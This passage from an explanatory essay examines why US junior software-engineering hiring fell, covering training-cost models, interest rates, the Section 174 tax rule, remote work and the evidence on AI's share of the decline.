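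The effect also seems to depend on where a graduate studied. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell most among people from mid-ranked universities, and less among those from the most and least selective ones. Their figures cover all subjects, so the pattern may not hold for computer science. If it does, the computer science degrees that have lost the most value are those from mid-ranked universities, which used to lead to a secure first job at an ordinary software company.

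### Who pays for training

Firms can't easily replace senior engineers if nobody trains juniors. The economist Gary Becker explained why firms spend too little on teaching general skills, meaning those that are useful to other employers. The firm pays for the training, but a rival can then hire the worker for a higher salary. Programming is largely a general skill. At the online retailer whose engineers learned from sitting near each other, those whose teams had sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs.

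Garicano argues that firms used to get a return on training juniors by having them do useful work while they learned. A law firm could charge clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. In software, juniors fixed small bugs and wrote simple features. If AI does this work, firms get much less in return for training juniors.

Suppose a firm spends $130,000 on a new developer in her first year, including the time colleagues spend teaching her, and $120,000 in each of the next two years. The table shows the value of her work minus these costs.

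| | Before AI | AI does much of the simple work | AI also makes trained developers more valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −$40,000 | −$80,000 | −$80,000 |
| Year 2 | +$20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Year 3 | +$40,000 | +$40,000 | +$100,000 |
| Total | +$20,000 | −$40,000 | +$20,000 |

The total is the same in the first and last columns, but the firm takes a larger risk with AI. If she leaves after two years, it has lost $80,000 instead of $20,000. A rival also has more reason to hire her, because her work in the third year is worth $220,000 and the firm is paying her at most $120,000. The firm could lose most of the gain that made her worth training. Her knowledge of the firm's own code protects the firm somewhat, because that knowledge is worth less to a rival.

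### Garicano and Rayo's model of a training bargain

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model whether training novices is still profitable for experts. They conclude that training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI if a trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

1. A fully trained developer produces *G* dollars of work a year. A trainee has no savings to pay for her training and can't credibly promise to pay later. She pays by working, and the senior keeps the value of what she produces beyond her living costs, which the example ignores.
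2. The senior decides how fast to teach. The trainee can leave at any time and earn what her current knowledge is worth, so she stays only if finishing the training is worth at least as much.
3. If training lasts *T* years and the interest rate is *r*, the promise of earning *G* at the end is worth *Ge*^(−*rT*) a year at the start. The senior therefore starts her at that level and lets her output grow by *r* a year.
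4. The senior's total gain, discounted to the start, is *TGe*^(−*rT*). A longer training period gives the senior more years of her work, but she has to start at a lower level. The gain is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, and she then starts at *G*/*e*. At an interest rate of 20%, training lasts five years.
5. AI can now do work worth *A* a year at almost no cost. A trainee who can do no more than that is of no use, so she has to start at *A* or above. If *G*/*A* is more than *e*, she would have started above *A* anyway and training lasts as long as before. If it is less, the senior has to teach her more at the start and has less left to trade for her work. Training shortens to ln(*G*/*A*)/*r* years.

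With invented figures, the model gives the following results:

| Value of AI's work alone | Value of a trained developer's work | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | – | 100 | 100 |
| $50,000 | $330,000 | 6.6 | 100 | 110 |
| $150,000 | $360,000 | 2.4 | 88 | 119 |
| $250,000 | $360,000 | 1.4 | 36 | 83 |
| $340,000 | $360,000 | 1.1 | 6 | 18 |

In the last two columns, 100 is the level before AI. When the ratio is 2.4, training is still more profitable than before, because a trained developer has become more valuable. A ratio below *e* therefore removes the guarantee without necessarily making training unprofitable. But as AI catches up with trained developers, juniors become less able to exchange their work for training. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says "the currency that apprentices are using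 to buy knowledge is vanishing."

The model fits a law partner with a trainee better than it fits a software company. Programmers can learn much of their trade from public code and documentation, so a senior engineer can't control how fast a junior learns. Software firms also usually pay juniors well from the start. The simplified version also overstates the return on training, because it credits the senior with all of the trainee's work once the trainee outperforms AI, although the firm gains only what the trainee adds beyond what AI could do. Nobody appears to have measured the ratio for programmers, but AI's side of it has clearly been rising, as agents now finish tasks that take a skilled person hours.

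Several remedies would help pay for training. Trainees could agree to stay for a period afterwards at lower pay, which would protect the firm from losing them to rivals but make it harder for them to leave. Governments could share the cost, as in Singapore, which according to Garicano refunds up to 90% of wages during certified training. Rayo would prefer universities to teach general principles well enough for graduates to start work at a level above AI's, which would move much of the cost to students and taxpayers.

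### Ide's model of who learns from whom

Even if firms hire as many juniors as before, the next generation of engineers could be less skilled. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. Much of this skill is tacit, so novices can only learn it by working alongside someone who has it. Each expert needs novices to do routine tasks and hires several.

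Novices compete to work for the best experts because what they learn there will raise their later earnings. They would accept very low pay, but pay can't fall below zero, and they can't borrow against their future skills because a lender couldn't repossess them. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places. When AI takes over routine tasks, these experts need fewer novices for each project, and the novices they no longer need go to work for weaker experts.

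Suppose there are ten novices and three experts with skills of 100, 80 and 60, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they work for. Before AI, the two best experts take five novices each and the third can't afford any, so the next generation has an average skill of 90. With AI, the two best need only three each, and the other four novices work for the weakest expert. All ten still have jobs, and output rises at first because the third expert can now produce. But the average skill of the next generation, which trains the one after it, falls to 78.

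AI can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the best expert enough supervision time to run two projects with three novices each, she trains six. If the second-best trains the other four, the average skill rises to 92. Ide thinks that early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but that evidence consists mostly of the falls in junior employment and anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms. Nobody has yet tracked where juniors go now that top technology companies no longer hire them.

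In the model, a novice learns only from her own employer and picks up everything her mentor knows. Programmers change jobs often, read each other's code and contribute to open-source projects, so a weak first employer probably matters less for them. Still, the engineers at the retailer gained a lot from colleagues' feedback on their code.

### Will there be a shortage of senior engineers?

AI could make it cheaper to train juniors. In the example of the new developer, if colleagues' teaching accounts for $30,000 of her first-year cost, an AI tutor that replaced all of it would cut the three-year loss from $40,000 to $10,000. But programmers who used AI to learn a new library understood it less well afterwards than those who learned without it, and a junior who learns from an agent misses corrections that a colleague would have offered unasked. Cheaper teaching is therefore likely to help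 only if she learns as much from it.

Firms that keep hiring juniors while their rivals hold back could also benefit. They would have more good graduates to choose from, and AI would help those graduates produce useful work sooner. If starting salaries fell by $15,000 a year, the hire that lost the firm $40,000 over three years would instead make it $5,000. Salaries haven't fallen like this so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young workers. Some of the fall in hiring may also be temporary. If firms stopped hiring because they overestimated what AI could soon do, as Hosseini and Lichtinger think possible, they have reason to start again.

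Firms may also need fewer senior engineers. Suppose an industry has 100 seniors, and each year four leave and four trained juniors replace them. If firms cut junior hiring by a quarter, the number of seniors stays at 100 until the first smaller group becomes senior, perhaps five years later. It then falls by about one a year, to roughly 90 after another decade. If AI makes each senior 30% more productive over those 15 years, the industry can still produce 17% more software. A shortage would appear only if demand grew by more than that.

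Software output in the United States has recently grown by about 9% a year, so demand could easily grow that fast. Whether a shortage of senior engineers follows depends on how much more productive they become and whether AI learns to do their work too. Firms won't know either of these things for years. A company that finds in 2035 that it needs more senior engineers can't train them quickly, because it would have had to hire them as juniors around 2030.

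## Whether AI caused the fall in hiring

US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from a peak of 239,000 in 2022. AI caused part of this fall only if companies would have hired more engineers without it. Nobody can observe how many they would have hired, so any estimate of AI's share depends on an assumption about that number. If companies would have hired 130,000 engineers without AI, then AI reduced hiring by 17,000, or about 13% of the fall. If hiring would have recovered to 180,000, AI reduced it by 67,000, just over half of the fall. If hiring would have dropped to 100,000, AI increased it by 13,000.

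Causes can also overlap. A manager may leave a post empty because money is tight and an agent can cover the work, when neither reason alone would have been enough. That post counts in full towards both causes, so the shares of different causes can add up to more than 100%. AI can also reduce hiring without doing anyone's work, for instance if managers stop recruiting because they expect better tools, or cut staff to pay for AI. Those losses are an effect of AI, but they don't show that it can replace programmers.

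### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and raised them faster than at any time in four decades. Software firms are sensitive to rates because they pay developers now for products that earn money later. A project that will earn $150,000 in five years is worth about $136,000 today at an interest rate of 2%, but only $97,500 at 9%. If the project costs $100,000 in salaries, the firm would hire for it at 2% but not at 9%.

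The main case for this explanation comes from *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in AI not being blamed. They report that about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI work in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Young people also tend to suffer most in a slowdown, because firms usually stop hiring before they lay people off.

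Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found the 19% gap in young people's employment, disagree. Both sides rely on the same 2020 study of interest rates and occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks harder. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the study's estimates for each occupation and finds that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction work, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. The most AI-exposed young workers fell behind in both rate-sensitive and other occupations. Adjusting for rate sensitivity narrowed the gap between the most and least AI-exposed occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

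Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that that test's estimates come from interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. The estimates may therefore miss the effect of higher rates on software start-ups that depend on investors' money. Higher rates are a poor explanation for job losses among young bookkeepers and receptionists, but they remain a good candidate for the fall in software hiring in 2022.

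### Over-hiring in the pandemic

Software companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, when people did more of their work and shopping online. A firm that hired too many people can return to its intended size by not replacing those who leave. If it has 120 engineers and needs 100, this takes about 21 months when 10% leave each year, and about three and a half years when 5% do. Fewer people leave when jobs are hard to find, so a firm with too many engineers in mid-2022 could still have been shrinking at the end of 2025.

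Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction after the pandemic hiring boom would have ended by late 2022, when exposed occupations returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs. Young workers in those occupations have kept losing ground since. This is a good argument about exposed occupations as a whole, but the correction probably took longer for programmers because their boom was unusually large, with job postings at more than twice their pre-pandemic level in 2022.

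### The tax on software salaries

A 2017 law changed Section 174 of the US tax code, starting in 2022. Before then, companies could deduct the whole cost of research, including developers' pay, from the same year's income. Afterward, they had to spread the deduction over five years for work in the United States and fifteen for work abroad, according to *Defining software development costs* in The Tax Adviser.

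The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?* gives the example of a company with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' pay. It made no profit, but in 2022 it could deduct only 10% of the pay, so it owed tax on $900,000. The next table extends the example, assuming constant revenue and pay and a 21% tax rate.

| Year under the rule | Tax if the developers are in the US | Tax if they are abroad |
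|---|---|---|
| 1 | $189,000 | $203,000 |
| 2 | $147,000 | $189,000 |
| 3 | $105,000 | $175,000 |
| 4 | $63,000 | $161,000 |
| 5 | $21,000 | $147,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $133,000 |

The first year's tax bill nearly equals the cost of a $200,000 engineer, so a company without spare cash might have to lay one off. If a US team stays the same size, the bill then shrinks as deductions from earlier years accumulate. A company that keeps adding developers always deducts less than it spends, so the rule in effect taxed growth.

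Congress reversed the rule for domestic research on 4 July 2025. The change covers tax years that began after 31 December 2024, and companies can also recover costs they had not yet deducted, according to PwC's *IRS provides a clear path on new options for domestic R&E expenditures* (2025). Guidance from the US tax authority, the IRS (2025), explains how companies can use the change.

Quartz links the tax rule to half a million layoffs of technology workers. Its evidence is that the layoffs came after the rule took effect, but they also came after interest rates rose. The timing fits only loosely. Software job postings began falling in spring 2022 and have risen since May 2025, two months before the reversal became law. The rule also treated junior and senior pay the same way, so it can't easily explain why juniors fared worse. And it can't explain why junior hiring fell in countries with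 different tax laws.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reject the tax explanation because the gap for young workers barely changes when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations. That shows the tax rule did not cause the wider pattern, but this check leaves out programmers. The rule may well have reduced hiring of programmers in 2022 and 2023, especially at small companies, and nobody seems to have measured by how much.

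### Offshoring and remote work

Companies may be hiring engineers in cheaper countries instead of in the US. Remote work makes this easier, because a team that already meets online can add someone in India or Poland without changing how it works. US tax law discourages it, because companies must still spread their deductions for software development abroad over fifteen years. For this reason, The Pragmatic Engineer expects US companies to hire more at home. Offshoring could partly explain why engineering openings are rising worldwide while hiring of engineers in the US is falling, but there is little direct evidence for it.

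Remote work could also reduce junior hiring by making new people harder to supervise and teach, as the study of the online retailer's engineers suggests. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared this explanation with AI as a cause, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

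When AI exposure was considered alone, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) than in those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). Suitability for remote work, considered alone, gave about the same result. When both effects were estimated together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

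The two kinds of exposure are hard to separate because they affect mostly the same jobs. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77, so one predicts about 60% of the variation in the other. Software developers are near the top of both, so comparing occupations gives little evidence of which kind of exposure reduced their hiring.

Lambert and Schindler therefore also looked at actual remote work. Firms and regions whose job advertisements offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors from 2023 to 2025 than others with a similar mix of jobs. This is stronger evidence, but firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Some of the apparent effect of remote work may be an effect of AI.

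In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data, adjusting for remote work cuts the gap for the youngest workers only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Young people also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and defined juniors by role, while the payroll study defines them by age. Neither result is clearly better, and AI and remote work have probably both contributed.

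### A fall that began before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet used 238 million US job postings to show that demand in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then dropped sharply. The peak came before programmers got GitHub Copilot in June 2022 and before ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

They also doubt that firms could have replaced people so quickly. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only started letting companies build ChatGPT into their own programs that March, and it didn't release a version with security guarantees for businesses until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months.

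*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found similar timing in unemployment insurance claims. It estimated the chance that a worker in each broad occupation and state was claiming benefits in a given month. For computer and mathematical workers, that chance began to rise in early 2022, rose more than in any other group, and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. California and Washington, where many large technology companies have their headquarters, were among the few states where it rose after the release.

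Unemployment claims data miss most new graduates, who often can't claim because they have not yet had a job. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 started jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates had, and this gap also opened months before ChatGPT's release.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, similarly concludes that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but is not its main driver. It measures exposure by what people actually use AI for, giving more weight to tasks they hand over completely. Postings in exposed occupations began to fall behind those in other occupations before 2022. The trend did not clearly change after ChatGPT's release, and the gap has been stable since 2023.

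Both analyses of postings also found that junior and senior openings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. This seems to contradict Westby and colleagues, who found that junior openings for software developers fell relative to senior ones. The studies cover different occupations and define "junior" differently. Iscenko and Curto Millet used seniority labels inferred from job titles and descriptions, while Westby and colleagues used the years of experience that employers asked for. Employers mostly raised those requirements without changing the titles, so a measure that relies on titles would miss much of the change.

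### The reply, and why the gap kept widening

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted part of the timing objection in February 2026. They had run a stricter analysis that compares jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's jobs equally, such as a shortage of investors' money. In that analysis, the decline for young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall.

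Brynjolfsson and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the decline has not reversed. They argue that a passing shock would have faded, particularly once interest rates began to fall. In the stricter analysis, the decline grew from 13% in July 2025 to about 16% in October. Fortune (2026) reported that the gap had widened by roughly half a percentage point a month through April 2026.

But a single lasting drop in hiring would also widen the gap for years. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 every year and they all stay, so it employs 400 people aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring to 80 a year and keeps it there, that number falls to 380 after one year, 360 after two and 320 after four, when it stops falling. The single cut lowers employment in the age group by about 0.4 percentage points a month for four years.

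A stable gap in job postings can produce a widening gap in employment, which could reconcile the New York Fed's finding with the payroll data. This also weakens the argument that a steadily widening employment gap must have a steadily growing cause. If hiring in exposed jobs dropped between 2022 and the end of 2023 and then held steady, the employment gap should stop growing by about the end of 2027. Widening after that would be much better evidence that AI is taking over more junior work.

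In the states with the highest use of Claude relative to their workforce, employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19%, more than in other states. This is only weak evidence that AI caused the decline, because those states probably also have more technology firms and remote workers.

For software engineers, the timing suggests that AI played a small part at first. Hires have fallen by 17% since January 2024, which implies that companies were then hiring about 136,000 engineers a year. About four-fifths of the fall from the 2022 peak had therefore happened before 2024. But AI could still account for more than a fifth of the total fall, because hiring might have recovered without it.

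### Firms that adopt AI and their rivals

Firms that use AI differ from firms that don't in ways that affect hiring, which complicates comparisons between them, even though such comparisons seem to avoid the timing problem. Adopters tend to be larger, and growing firms may have more money to spend on new tools. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites research that found firms increased employment by 10% in the two years after adopting paid AI services. Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, found that junior employment fell at adopters.

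Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because adoption affects rivals. Suppose two invoicing companies employ 100 people each. One adopts AI and can serve its old customers with 90 people, but it wins customers from its rival and keeps all 100. The rival loses those customers and cuts its staff to 85. The comparison shows the adopter doing better by 15 jobs, although the industry has lost 15 jobs because of AI. If both companies instead stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, the comparison shows no effect.

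The most detailed comparison is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It covered 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI. Early-career employment had fallen in several of them, including software development, as in the United States.

Workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots did not lose more young workers than other workplaces. Total hours didn't change either, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption explains at most about a quarter of the national decline in the early-career share of jobs, and their central estimate is close to zero. AI lowered that share by no more than a third of a percentage point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. These were 43% of workplaces,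 so AI accounts for at most 0.14 points of a total decline of about 0.6 points.

The Danish study compares more use of AI with less, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. Its data end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, and its estimates for software developers alone are imprecise.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that AI's effects on adopters' rivals must be small, because AI changed so little at the adopters. This is convincing for firms that compete for the same customers and staff, but it doesn't account for firms' expectations about AI. They suggest that hiring freezes in anticipation of AI may help explain the national decline. Those freezes would be an effect of AI, even though they don't depend on which firms use it.

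### What companies say

Many companies now attribute their job cuts to AI. On 6 July 2026, *TechCrunch* published a list of major technology layoffs in which the companies mentioned AI. A month earlier, *Outlook Business* reported that AI had become the leading reason for job cuts. Salesforce's chief executive credits AI with higher productivity, and the company reportedly plans to stop hiring software engineers.

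Executives have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, points out that a chief executive would be prouder to announce AI-driven cuts than to admit having hired too many people. Salesforce also sells AI agents, so reporting its own savings from AI advertises its product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that technology companies were "AI-washing" their layoffs. In March the investor Marc Andreessen called AI layoffs a farce and said companies were 75% overstaffed. But both men profit from AI and would rather the public didn't blame it for unemployment.

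Companies can also have reasons to play down AI's effect on jobs. An employer that wants its engineers to use agents gains nothing by telling them that they will lose their jobs to the agents. Confidential surveys reduce the incentives to overstate or understate AI's effect, because outsiders don't learn how each firm answered. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in a US Census Bureau survey said AI had affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. The survey covered firms of every kind, so this figure is weak evidence about software companies.

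Most of the effect also comes through reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and companies that quietly stop recruiting graduates don't announce it. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper, found that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the workforce. Human resources executives likewise told researchers that AI shows up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to SIEPR.

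### A test that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in who stopped hiring and what happens next.

| Cause | Where hiring should have fallen most | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Firms that rely on loans or investors | Recovery as rates fall |
| Over-hiring | Firms that grew fastest in 2020–22 | Recovery once surplus staff have left |
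| Section 174 | US firms with many developers and little cash | Recovery in the US after mid-2025 |
| Offshoring | Firms that expanded abroad | Growth abroad without recovery at home |
| Remote work | Remote teams, especially for juniors | Recovery where teams return to the office |
| AI | Teams whose work agents do well | Further falls as agents improve |

Researchers could check these predictions together if they had firms' records of hires by level and country, each team's use of AI, where its members worked and how much cash the firm held. The University of Warwick, where Lambert works, has called for detailed workplace data on AI adoption for this reason. The most useful comparison would be among teams that sit together in an office. If heavy users of agents hire fewer juniors than light users, remote work can't explain the difference.

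Teams would still have chosen how much AI to use, and rivals would still react. A randomised trial could avoid both problems by dividing the software industry into small markets, such as software for dentists or hotels. The organisers would pay for generous use of coding agents at every firm in a random half of the markets, then compare total hiring between the two halves. If one dental software company took customers from another, the total would include both the jobs it added and the jobs its rival lost.

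The trial would need many markets and several years. Firms in the other half would use AI too, so it would measure the effect of using more AI rather than of using AI at all. It would also not detect hiring freezes based on what managers expect of AI, because managers in both halves read the same news. To detect those freezes, the organisers could ask managers each year how much of their developers' work they expect AI to do, and check whether the firms with the highest expectations cut hiring before their own teams became faster.
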